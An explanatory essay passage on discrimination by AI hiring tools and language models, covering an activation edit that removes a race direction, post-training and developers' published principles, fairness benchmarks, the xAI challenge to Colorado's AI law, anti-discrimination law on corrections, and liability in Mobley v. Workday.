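Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose that u is (0.6, 0.8) and b is 5. A word in a résumé has the activation (5, 5) under a white-sounding name and (2.6, 1.8) under a Black-sounding one. These lie at 7 and 3 along u. The edit moves both to 5 along u, where both become (3.8, 3.4), so the later layers receive the same activation for that word under either name. If the two activations had also differed in another direction, that difference would have remained.

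A simpler edit sets the position along u to zero instead of the midpoint. This worked on two of the models but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers, probably because zero can be far from any value they normally produce.

With the midpoint edit, the remaining gaps were typically under one point and always below 2.5. The cost in general ability was small for three of the four models, as their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, show:

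| Model | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

The edit also removed most of the gap between the colleges, although the researchers had found the direction for race from separate texts that did not rely on colleges. If the models had favoured Howard for its courses, removing this direction should have made little difference. The result therefore supports the view that the models were inferring race. It also means that the method can reduce the effect of a proxy that nobody has listed.

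The method requires access to the activations, so when an employer uses a commercial model over the internet, only the developer can apply it. Karvonen and Marks tested it only on open-weight models, and only for bias between Black and white candidates and between men and women. Their requests mostly lacked detailed job descriptions. They also cite an earlier attempt to edit race out of two smaller models, which removed about half of the bias and worked poorly when the wording of the request changed.

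It is also unclear how much the edit affects decision quality. In tests that had shown no bias, it changed the average share of candidates accepted by at most 1.8 percentage points, but a model can accept the same number of people while choosing different ones. The edit does not address indirect discrimination either. If a model marks candidates down for career breaks, it will still reject more women after the edit, because the breaks remain on their résumés.

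### Examples, comparisons and written principles

Developers shape how a model treats groups mainly through post-training, whose materials include example answers and preference comparisons. To make the examples, people or other models write good answers to sample requests, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar ones. In a preference comparison, a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A common method trains a separate model to predict these choices, then trains the language model to write answers that the separate model rates highly.

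Written principles can replace some of the human raters. Fortune (2026) explains that Anthropic's models use a document called a constitution to critique and revise their own answers during training. One of the principles that Anthropic (2023) published was to choose the answer that most respects "fair treatment, and protection against discrimination".

These methods are good at correcting problems that are visible in a single answer. A rater can mark down a stereotype, but a one-word refusal to interview a woman contains no offensive language. To tell whether it was discriminatory, the rater would need to know how the model would have answered if the candidate had been a man. This may partly explain why, in Hofmann and colleagues' study, post-training improved what models wrote about African Americans but hardly changed their judgements of people who wrote in African American English.

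Tamkin and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why Claude 2.0 favoured some groups. The raters may have had different preferences from the average American voter, or the model may have overgeneralised from examples meant to counter racism and sexism. Wang and colleagues' hiring study found that post-training enlarged the effects of race, sex and disability. They also examined Olmo 3's internal signals and found that, by the final layer, post-training had shifted them towards hiring women and Black candidates and slightly against hiring disabled candidates. This suggests that an edit for disability might be feasible too, although researchers would have to find the direction and test it.

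A developer could train for equal treatment more directly by using pairs. It would give the model each file twice, with only the name or pronoun changed, and add a penalty to the usual training error:

total error = usual error + λ × (difference in log odds)²

The developer chooses λ, which sets how much equal treatment counts. If the model gives one version a 60% chance of an interview and the other 50%, the log odds differ by 0.41 and the penalty is 0.16λ. Training can reduce the penalty only by bringing the two answers closer. This method would correct the model's response only to signals that appear in the pairs, and Karvonen and Marks's results suggest the pairs would also need realistic details about employers.

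### What developers' rules promise

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, tells Claude by default never to help with clearly illegal actions against users, including "illegal discrimination based on protected characteristics". This default applies even if the operator (the business that has built a product on Claude) instructs otherwise. But when a recruiter pastes in résumés, the recruiter is the user and the applicants are third parties, so the default does not cover them. They are protected instead by the document's more general guidance about weighing harm to others.

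The constitution, written mainly by Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, lists "Equal and fair treatment of all individuals" and "Protection of vulnerable groups" among the values to weigh. These two values can conflict when a model chooses between candidates, and the list doesn't rank them. The constitution generally favors good judgement over fixed rules, but acknowledges that relying on judgement means losing some "predictability, transparency, and evaluability". That loss is serious in hiring, where an auditor needs to know what the model should have done.

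OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists a rule headed "Uphold fairness" in the February 2025 version. The October version, cited here as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), called human rights "paramount" to its mission. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

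These documents are evidence of what developers intend. Anthropic had published its principle about discrimination two years before Karvonen and Marks found the gap in Claude 4 Sonnet. The company promises to be open about departures from its intentions, for example in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Such a report would be useful to an employer only if it included paired tests on realistic decisions, because a model can describe discrimination as wrong and still discriminate.

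### When a model should tell groups apart

Training a model to treat everyone alike can overcorrect. In 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. Variety is a reasonable default when someone asks for a picture of a doctor, because the request leaves race open. Gemini failed to distinguish this from a request for a German soldier in 1943, which doesn't leave race open in the same way.

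*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) treats this as one case of a wider problem. It reports that Claude described military fitness requirements as the same for men and women, and that Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China. Of the 37 earlier fairness tests for language models it reviews, 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences.

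They therefore wrote 16,000 questions, half of which call for treating groups differently and half for treating them the same. One asks which applicants a synagogue may limit its search to when hiring an executive director. The right answer is Reform Jews, because US law gives religious organisations an exception. Another concerns a shop that forbids headwear. The shop may have to accommodate an applicant's hijab, but not a baseball cap.

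The first score, difference awareness, is the share of questions in the first half that the model gets right. The second, contextual awareness, is the number of those right answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of times the model wrongly distinguishes between groups in the second half. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right in the first half and wrongly picks a group 200 times in the second. It scores 60% on difference awareness and 600/800, or 75%, on contextual awareness. A model that ignores groups scores zero on difference awareness. A model that always picks a group could score 100% on difference awareness but only 50% on contextual awareness.

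The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 95% on two popular older tests but seldom above 75% on the new ones. More capable models did better on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness. The results may not hold for current models, but they show that a model can score well on the older tests and still do poorly on the new ones.

Anti-bias instructions nearly always reduced difference awareness. One of the four tested was the "technical issue" instruction from Tamkin and colleagues, which had almost removed the bias in Claude 2.0. After such instructions, a model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. Instructions to pay more attention to differences raised difference awareness but also led models to distinguish between groups when they should not.

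Half of the questions concern facts, such as asylum law, and half concern values. One values question is whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts, and the answer key counts "yes" as correct. Someone who opposes such efforts would reject that answer, so Wang, Phan and colleagues advise users to choose the question sets that fit their purpose instead of averaging them all. The legal questions are less open to dispute, but they come from only 66 situations, each reworded about 15 times. The tests also leave out medicine, where ignoring differences such as the incomplete family histories of Black patients can do physical harm.

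### Removing group information or teaching when it matters

Removing group information suits decisions that it should hardly ever affect, which usually include choosing whom to interview. This approach is also easier to check, because a paired test needs no answer key. To teach a model when groups matter, someone has to write the correct answers, and people disagree about many of them.

Even in hiring, though, a model sometimes needs to consider a protected trait. If an applicant asks for a wheelchair-accessible interview room, the employer may have to provide one, and a model edited to ignore disability might overlook the request. An employer could use an edited model to assess qualifications and an unedited one to arrange interviews.

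A general assistant needs information about traits such as sex and race, because someone may ask it about the military draft right after asking it to review résumés. Editing has an advantage over retraining here because whoever runs the model can switch the edit on for one task and off for the next. This works only when the tasks are easy to separate, and in medicine they often are not. A patient's sex affects the risk of breast cancer, but the patient's race is no reason to withhold a painkiller.

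## Whether correcting a disparity is itself discrimination

A developer who sets out to narrow a gap between groups has race or sex in mind from the start. Critics argue that this makes the correction a form of discrimination too:

1. Treating people differently because of race or sex is wrong, and usually unlawful.
2. A designer who adjusts a model to narrow a gap between groups treats people differently because of race or sex.
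3. The adjustment is therefore wrong, and usually unlawful.

Most of the dispute is about the middle claim. An employer who advertises in a second newspaper to reach more Black applicants acts with race in mind but reads every application in the same way. An employer who adds ten points to each Black applicant's score treats applications differently depending on the applicant's race. The argument clearly covers the added points but probably not the advertising. Most corrections to a model fall between these two cases.

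### The suit against Colorado

The argument reached a federal court in Denver in April 2026. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected attribute. It exempted systems whose sole purpose was to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the language model Grok, sued on 9 April to stop the law from taking effect. The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April, its first intervention in a case against a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*.

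Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) sets out the department's two claims. The first is that the law compels discrimination. A company that fears liability based on statistics alone will adjust its model until the statistics match. Jobs and admissions places are limited, so raising one group's numbers means deliberately turning away members of another. The second claim is that the exemption authorises discrimination in the name of diversity.

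The claim about compulsion is the strongest version of the argument because it doesn't require a designer who wants to favour anyone. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* quotes the department's prediction that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". But the definition covered only "unlawful" impact, and under ordinary disparate-impact law a company can keep a rule it can justify. The point about limited places is also too broad. When an employer drops a useless diploma requirement, some people with diplomas lose jobs they would have got, but few would call that discrimination against them.

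The claim about the exemption applies more narrowly than the department suggests, since expanding a pool of applicants is different from choosing among them. It still has some merit, because the exemption seems to cover a company that expands its pool by showing a job advertisement only to women.

xAI adds a claim about free speech. xAI's complaint describes every choice in developing Grok as an expressive act, like a newspaper's choice of what to print. On this view, a duty to prevent disparate impact forces the company to change what it expresses, and the exemption shows that the state favours one side of a political argument. xAI says that every way of meeting the duty requires altering the training data, the model's architecture or its fine-tuning. (Its own examples include rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each request, which alters none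 of these.)

This claim is more plausible for some outputs than for others. A model that screens résumés may also answer questions about history, so retraining it for hiring could change what it tells a reader about politics. But a recommendation to reject an applicant is part of a hiring decision as well as a piece of text. If a manager writes "don't hire her, she's a woman" and the employer acts on it, the Constitution does not protect the employer from a discrimination claim.

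David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to such corrections on grounds of accuracy, writing that developers should not have to "alter truthful output to comply with DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Accuracy is a standard for estimates, such as a 70% chance that someone will repay a loan, but not for the threshold for approving the loan, which reflects a choice about which mistakes to accept. The estimates themselves are inaccurate before any adjustment if the labels are biased, as when arrests are used to measure offending and policing is unequal.

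xAI also warns that developers may overcorrect. The tests in which language models favoured women and Black applicants give this worry some support, although those models came from developers' own choices and Colorado's law never took effect.

### A case without a ruling

No court has decided any of these questions. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved a pause in enforcement that both sides wanted. Colorado's attorney general may not enforce the 2024 law, or any replacement passed in the same session, for conduct that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI must make that request within 28 days of the state's final rules. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) describes the agreement as protecting xAI, but the order, as recorded on the docket, is not limited to one company.

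The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It drops the duty to prevent discriminatory results and relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026). The claim that Colorado compels companies to rebalance their models therefore mostly no longer applies. McDermott still expects xAI and the department to challenge the new law. xAI's objection to compulsory disclosures would apply more readily, since developers must still give deployers technical documents. A federal court had already refused to suspend a California law on disclosing training data while xAI challenged it, and xAI appealed.

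The rules were still an interim draft in late October, when the US Chamber of Commerce commented on them in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). By 16 November, the only new docket entries concerned a lawyer's withdrawal. The replacement is due to apply from 1 January 2027, but under the wording of the April order, the attorney general could not yet enforce it.

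### Three Supreme Court decisions

Earlier decisions give some idea of how the courts might rule. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court treated New Haven's decision to discard the results of a firefighters' exam as discrimination. It added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court ruled against Harvard and the University of North Carolina, which had counted race in favour of some applicants. Universities may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected her life, if they treat it as evidence about her as an individual.

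In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a heterosexual woman claimed that her employer had denied her a promotion and then demoted her because of her sexual orientation. The Supreme Court held unanimously that members of majority groups need no extra evidence to bring such a claim. A man who receives a lower score from a hiring model because of his sex can therefore sue on the same terms as a woman.

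### From audits to separate thresholds

These decisions make it risky to use race in deciding about a particular person. They say less about using it to build or check the procedure. The corrections available to a developer can be arranged by how close race comes to the individual decision:

| Correction | Where race enters | Does an applicant's own recorded race affect the result? |
|---|---|---|
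| Auditing only | In comparing results | No |
| Choosing a better label | In noticing the fault | No |
| Choosing the less disparate of two models | In the choice of model | No |
| Reweighting the training data | In how much each old file counts | No, though proxies for it may |
| A threshold for each group | In every decision | Yes |

An audit doesn't change how anyone is treated, so the argument that correcting a disparity is itself discrimination doesn't apply to it. The Justice Department's complaint is about what happens after an audit, because a company that finds a disparity may feel pressure to act on it.

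Choosing a better label is almost as easy to defend. Comparing patients by race exposed the fault in the hospital program that predicted cost, but a hospital that wants to find sick patients has reason to predict illness instead, regardless of race. The change also helps white patients who are ill but whose care has cost little. One way to test such a change is to ask whether the designer would have made it if it had helped the other group. A designer who tried ten labels and kept whichever gave the best racial balance, relevant or not, would fail this test.

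The choice between two equally accurate models is harder because race is the deciding factor. In the earlier example, a bank that switches from the first model to the second lowers group A's approval rate from 60% to 50%, so at least ten applicants in A lose their loans. Critics can cite the "because of" test from *Feeney*. But that test concerns whether a decision was made because of its adverse effect on a group, and a bank can switch models to avoid needlessly disadvantaging B without wanting applicants in A to lose loans.

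In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), the law professor Pauline Kim argues that many corrections made while building a model are not disparate treatment, and so need no defence as affirmative action. She reasons that building a model involves many choices, and that no version is the neutral one to which applicants are entitled. If the bank had trained the second model first, the ten would have had nothing to complain about. She reads *Ricci* as mainly about people who had already taken a test and relied on its results.

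Title VII supports Kim on this point. An employer can lose a disparate-impact case by refusing a less discriminatory alternative, so if adopting one were disparate treatment, the statute would require employers to do something it also prohibits. The Constitution might still bar Congress from requiring it, and Justice Scalia predicted in *Ricci* that the Court would eventually have to address that conflict. In *Coalition for TJ* (2023), one appeals court upheld race-neutral admission rules that a Virginia school board had adopted partly to increase diversity, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

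Reweighting uses the race of past applicants to set how much their files count in training. Those applicants lose nothing, because their cases are already decided, and the trained model does not need to be given the race of new applicants. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman argues that the law does not forbid every use of racial classifications. She would sometimes let a person's race determine how much weight the model gives to other information about them, but their race would not count for or against them directly.

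Jason Bent's *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020) treats training under a race-aware fairness constraint as affirmative action and argues that both Title VII and the Constitution can allow it. Bent challenges the premise that differential treatment is unlawful more than the claim that correction is differential treatment. His Title VII argument can rely on older decisions that allowed employers to adopt voluntary plans to remedy imbalances in traditionally segregated jobs. His constitutional argument looks weaker since the 2023 Harvard ruling.

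The critics' argument applies most clearly to separate thresholds. If the threshold is 60% for group A and 40% for group B, an employer rejects someone in A with a 55% chance of being suitable and accepts someone in B with a 45% chance. The person in A would have got the job if he had belonged to B. The 1991 act that wrote the disparate-impact test into Title VII also forbade employers to adjust scores or use different cutoffs on employment-related tests by race, sex, religion or national origin. Kim's defence of choices made in building a model does not cover separate thresholds, because each decision depends on race.

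Yet some economists think this is where a correction belongs. In a 2018 paper also called *Algorithmic Fairness*, Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan consider a college that cares about its students' grades and its racial mix. They show that the college should make the most accurate predictions it can, using race if that helps, and then set thresholds to get the mix it wants. Hiding race from the model makes the predictions worse and serves neither aim. Their argument concerns how to reach a goal efficiently, so it doesn't establish that the goal is lawful.

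### Hidden corrections and irrelevant traits

The legal line encourages developers to use race or sex in training but withhold it when decisions are made. Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley examined this compromise in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2018). In one experiment, they invented applicants for a job in which only work experience mattered. On average, the men had more experience and the women had longer hair. A method that had to select men and women at similar rates, without seeing anyone's sex, gave credit for long hair. This helped some long-haired men and hurt some short-haired women.

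Suppose such a model gives one point for each year of experience and three for long hair, and hires anyone with ten points. It would reject a short-haired woman with nine years' experience and hire a long-haired woman with seven. If the employer instead openly required ten years from men and eight from women, it would hire the woman with nine years and reject the one with seven. Separate thresholds treat the sexes differently but still rank candidates of the same sex by experience, while the blind model changes that ranking because of hair length, which has nothing to do with the work.

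Lipton and colleagues conclude that open differential treatment is better than the hidden kind. They also prove that the blind methods generally lose more accuracy for the same reduction in disparity. This is awkward for American employers, because the open method is the one Congress most clearly forbade. Reweighting during training still works well when an input is purely a proxy, as in the neighbourhood example. Problems arise when the groups differ in something that does predict the label, because the model then has to offset that difference using whatever else reveals the group.

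### Equal treatment or repair

The rejected applicant with a 55% chance has a serious moral objection. He did not cause the gap between the groups, and the employer counted his race against him. He may have grown up poorer than the person who got the job. Separate thresholds help members of group B who are already near the cutoff but do nothing for those whose schooling kept them from applying. xAI also argues in its complaint, quoting the Harvard ruling, that such balancing has no "logical end point".

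The argument for correcting a disparity is that by treating Darnell's low income like anyone else's, a lender passes on the effects of the earlier discrimination that caused it. Both sides can appeal to the principle that like cases should be treated alike, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as compatible with rival measures of fairness. The principle doesn't settle whether two applicants are alike when they have the same score, or when they have shown the same talent and effort from different starting points.

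Using a separate threshold for each group is discrimination on the broad definition, but whether it is wrongful depends on the theory. On a harm account that gives extra weight to the badly off, it will often be justified if it really helps them. An employer who counts everyone's interests equally, and wants to reduce a damaging pattern of inequality, has not obviously shown the disrespect that concerns Eidelson. A modest preference for a long-excluded group also does not mark other people as inferior, which is what makes discrimination wrong on Hellman's account. The remaining objection is that separate thresholds put the burden of repair on a few applicants near the line, while a tax or a training programme spreads it widely. That seems a good reason to prefer other remedies where they exist, but not a reason to treat the original disparity as fair.

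The two principles also conflict less often than the debate suggests. If managers' ratings are biased, as in the earlier example, correcting them means that equally suitable people are treated equally, so even someone who cares only about equal treatment should support the correction. An employer that first investigates the ratings may therefore find that it faces a factual question about whether they are biased.

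### Positive action in Europe

Measures to correct a disparity can be differential treatment under EU law, but the law permits some of them, which lawyers call positive action. The EU treaties let member states keep or adopt "specific advantages" at work for the under-represented sex, and the directive on racial equality has a similar provision for disadvantages linked to race or ethnic origin.

The EU's Court of Justice has rejected rules that automatically prefer women. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule in Bremen that gave women priority over equally qualified men wherever women held fewer than half the posts. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule because the employer also had to consider reasons specific to an individual man that might favour him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could put a woman ahead of a better-qualified man. A 2022 directive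 goes further, requiring large listed companies whose boards have too few women or men to prefer the under-represented sex between equally qualified candidates, subject to exceptions. Britain's Equality Act also allows employers to favour an under-represented group when candidates are equally qualified, but not as a fixed policy.

A model that adds points to every woman's score would probably fail these tests, because it applies the preference automatically and can put a woman ahead of a better-qualified man. A system that identifies near-ties and leaves the choice to someone who looks at both candidates has a better chance of passing. The employer would still have to decide what counts as a tie, since the difference between scores of 81.2 and 80.9 can be far smaller than the model's error.

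## Who is responsible: developer, deployer or human reviewer

In AI-assisted hiring, a developer trains the model, an employer deploys it, and a recruiter often reviews its recommendation before anyone acts on it. If the decision about an applicant is discriminatory, each of them can blame one of the others.

### Why developers may owe more

The developer chooses the label, the training files and the inputs, and the deployer usually cannot inspect them. A hospital that used the care management program received a score for each patient, but could not tell from the score alone that the developer had used spending as a poor substitute for illness. An employer that receives a rating of "low" for an applicant is in the same position.

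A second reason is scale. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that arbitrariness alone does not make a decision wrong. If one employer rejects people because of some quirk in its methods, those applicants can apply elsewhere. But if many employers use the same model, or different models trained on the same data, the quirk can shut a person out of a whole field. Creel and Hellman call this systemic exclusion, and it can wrong people who belong to no protected group.

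Suppose that 1,000 qualified people each apply to ten employers, and each employer's model wrongly rejects 10% of them. That makes 1,000 wrongful rejections in total. If the ten models make independent mistakes, about 350 people are never wrongly rejected, and almost everyone else is wrongly rejected one to three times. The chance that a given person is rejected by all ten is one in ten billion. If all ten employers use the same model and it treats each applicant the same way every time, 900 people are never wrongly rejected and 100 are rejected by all ten. An audit of any single employer would find the same 10% error rate in both cases.

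Buying from different developers may not solve this. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems for text, images and speech, and found that some people were misclassified by every system available. When individual systems improved, the number of such people rarely fell.

A shared model can also hurt the employers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, proves that a tool can be more accurate than each employer's own judgement and still make hiring worse overall once every employer adopts it. In a simple case, two employers hire one after the other from three applicants, one of whom is outstanding. The software ranks her first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. A recruiter working alone ranks her first 50%, second 25% and last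 25%.

- If both employers use the software, they work from the same list, so one of them hires her whenever she is in the top two, which is 80% of the time.
- If both use their own recruiters, the first hires her 50% of the time. When the first misses her, the second hires her if she tops its own list (50%) or comes second to the applicant who has already gone (12.5%). The total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or 81%.

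Each employer would still do better with the software, whatever the other did, so neither has a reason to give it up. The loss here is tiny, and the proof concerns the quality of hires, not discrimination. But it means that employers acting sensibly on their own will not necessarily avoid a monoculture.

Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness, so that the same people are not rejected every time. This would help the 100 people in the example, but some others would be wrongly rejected. Randomness is less attractive where the model is right, since an applicant who lacks a nursing qualification should be rejected by every hospital.

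The third reason is that people who are refused rarely learn why. Experts quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) think this helps explain why there have been so few lawsuits, because many applicants do not know that an employer used AI. People cannot complain about discrimination they cannot detect, so the duty to look for it has to fall on somebody else.

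### What can be said for the developer

The experiments with fictitious résumés found that human selectors discriminate too. A model is easier to test than a manager, and Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that, with the right rules, algorithms could therefore make discrimination easier to detect than ever before.

This is a good reason not to ban such models, but it doesn't reduce the developer's duty. To test a model, an investigator needs the training data, the label and the model as it stood on the day of the decision. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues therefore want developers to keep these records. If the owner has overwritten the model or refuses to hand it over, investigating the model's decision is no easier than investigating the manager's.

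The developer has a better defence when the deployer chooses how to use the tool, but that choice makes the deployer responsible too without removing the developer's responsibility. For example, a developer may build a tool to find past applicants worth contacting again, and an employer may use its scores to reject new ones. The employer also sets the cutoff, writes the job description and decides whether anybody reads the low-scoring applications. Both companies can be liable for the same rejection, much as a manufacturer and a garage can both be at fault for a car's failed brakes.

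### *Mobley v. Workday*

American courts are working through this question in a case against Workday, whose software employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Mobley alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 with employers that use Workday's screening tools, and that he was rejected every time. He says one of the jobs closely matched work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor, and another employer rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He argues that the tools learned from biased data and could infer his race from his degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college,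 and his age from his graduation year.

A run of rejections may suggest discrimination but cannot prove much. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* that, by the plaintiffs' account, there were more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time, which could be many people among millions of applicants. Proving discrimination would require a comparison between groups.

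Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024. Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024) quotes her finding that it was unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools is allegedly discriminatory". Mobley amended the complaint, and the EEOC filed a brief arguing that a developer could be directly liable, as Seyfarth recounts.

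Lin's order of 12 July 2024 accepted one version of that idea. Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that if employers hand over a traditional function such as rejecting applicants, the company that performs it can be liable as their agent, whether software or a person does the rejecting. An earlier court had held a benefits administrator liable for using mortality tables to pay men more, and Lin saw no reason why it would have escaped liability if it had instead sold employers a program that made the same calculation.

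Under the order, however, if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in choosing. The order does not consider general-purpose language models, which fit neither case neatly. A model that picks the best five of forty résumés does take part in choosing, but its developer may not know that anyone is using it to hire.

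To show why developer liability matters, Lin described a developer that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out everyone from historically Black colleges, without telling the employers. The employers would lack the intent that disparate treatment requires, so unless the developer could be liable, nobody would answer for the intentional discrimination.

Workday won on other points. Lin ruled that the company was not an "employment agency", because it does not find candidates for employers. Lin also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because even if Workday knew that its tools had unequal effects, that knowledge alone would not amount to intent. The disparate-impact claims went ahead.

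On 16 May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the age claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend, if the employer received that result or the software rejected them automatically. Workday objected that hundreds of millions of people might be eligible, because employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period. Lin answered that people affected by alleged discrimination should not be left uninformed because it was widespread. The certification was preliminary and required only plausible allegations. Lin later ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched on its AI features, according to the trade publication HR Dive.

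The next important ruling, on 22 June 2026, concerned California's own discrimination law. Workday argued that the law did not cover people outside the state applying for jobs elsewhere. Lin disagreed, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed, trained and ran the tools from its headquarters in California. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, from Duane Morris, a firm that represents employers, explains that the ruling treats an agent as liable for its own conduct, even if the employer it acts for would not be liable under that law. For a developer, this could mean that its home state's law applies wherever its product is used. Lin also allowed a claim that the software penalises signs of illness, such as gaps in employment, but dismissed one about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

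In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that it made none of the decisions, that each customer configures the features, and that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. It adds that applicants describe the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not.

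That last comparison weakens any inference from personal experience, since most applications fail everywhere, but it doesn't test the software. Such a test would require comparing the scores of older and younger applicants. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not do this because the data the company handed over contain no ages. Graduation years might be used to estimate age, as Lin suggested in 2025. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

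An employer can still be liable for discrimination when its supplier is sued. According to the *Manhart* pension ruling of 1978, an employer cannot avoid its responsibilities by delegating a discriminatory program. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut has gone further, with a law that since October 2026 has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

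### Whether a human reviewer corrects the system

Workday's main defence is that recruiters decide. Whether that matters depends on how often recruiters depart from the software's suggestions. Kyra Wilson and colleagues tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), an experiment with 528 people and 16 occupations of high and low status. In each scenario, participants read a job description and five résumés. Two came from white men and two from equally qualified Black, Hispanic or Asian men. Names and memberships of student or professional groups signalled race. The fifth candidate was unqualified, which helped to disguise the study's purpose. Participants chose either alone or with recommendations from a simulated AI, which the researchers had made neutral or biased towards one group.

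Across 1,526 scenarios, people who worked alone or with a neutral AI chose candidates from each group at equal rates. People who worked with a biased AI favoured whichever group it favoured, up to 90% of the time. Some followed its recommendations even though they thought them poor or unimportant. Taking a test of their unconscious associations beforehand made people 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes, a small improvement compared with the effect of the biased AI.

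The experiment probably overstates how far recruiters defer to AI. The participants were not choosing colleagues, and because the four main candidates were equally good, they lost nothing by following the AI. A recruiter might resist a recommendation to interview someone plainly worse. But a slight bias in a model changes the result when candidates are nearly equal, so that is when a reviewer most needs to notice it.

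Reviewers are better at catching a model's errors when they have information the model lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault made a risk tool display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. They had the details of the call and the family's records, so they could see that some scores made no sense. A recruiter who sees only a résumé and a rating has little to check the rating against.

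Even a careful recruiter may fail to prevent discrimination, for two reasons. First, bias seldom shows in a single file. Joe Collier found the penalties at St George's by entering the same candidate twice, which a recruiter has no reason to do. Second, the software may determine which files the recruiter reads. Suppose 250 men and 250 women apply, all equally qualified, and the software passes on 30 men and 20 women. If the recruiter then interviews a fifth of each group, six men and four women get interviews. The recruiter has treated those 50 applicants fairly, but this does not help the 450 whom the software rejected.

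Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight they require. He adds that a nominal reviewer can make a flawed system look legitimate and take the blame for its failures. That seems right when a recruiter has two minutes per file and no power to change the tool. The objection is weaker for the hotline, where staff had the information they needed to disagree with the tool and did so.

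Making reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's advice may help. In an experiment about choosing healthier ingredients for meals, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that this and similar measures reduced people's reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. People also liked them less, and an employer that bought software to save time has a reason not to use them.

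### New York City's compulsory audits

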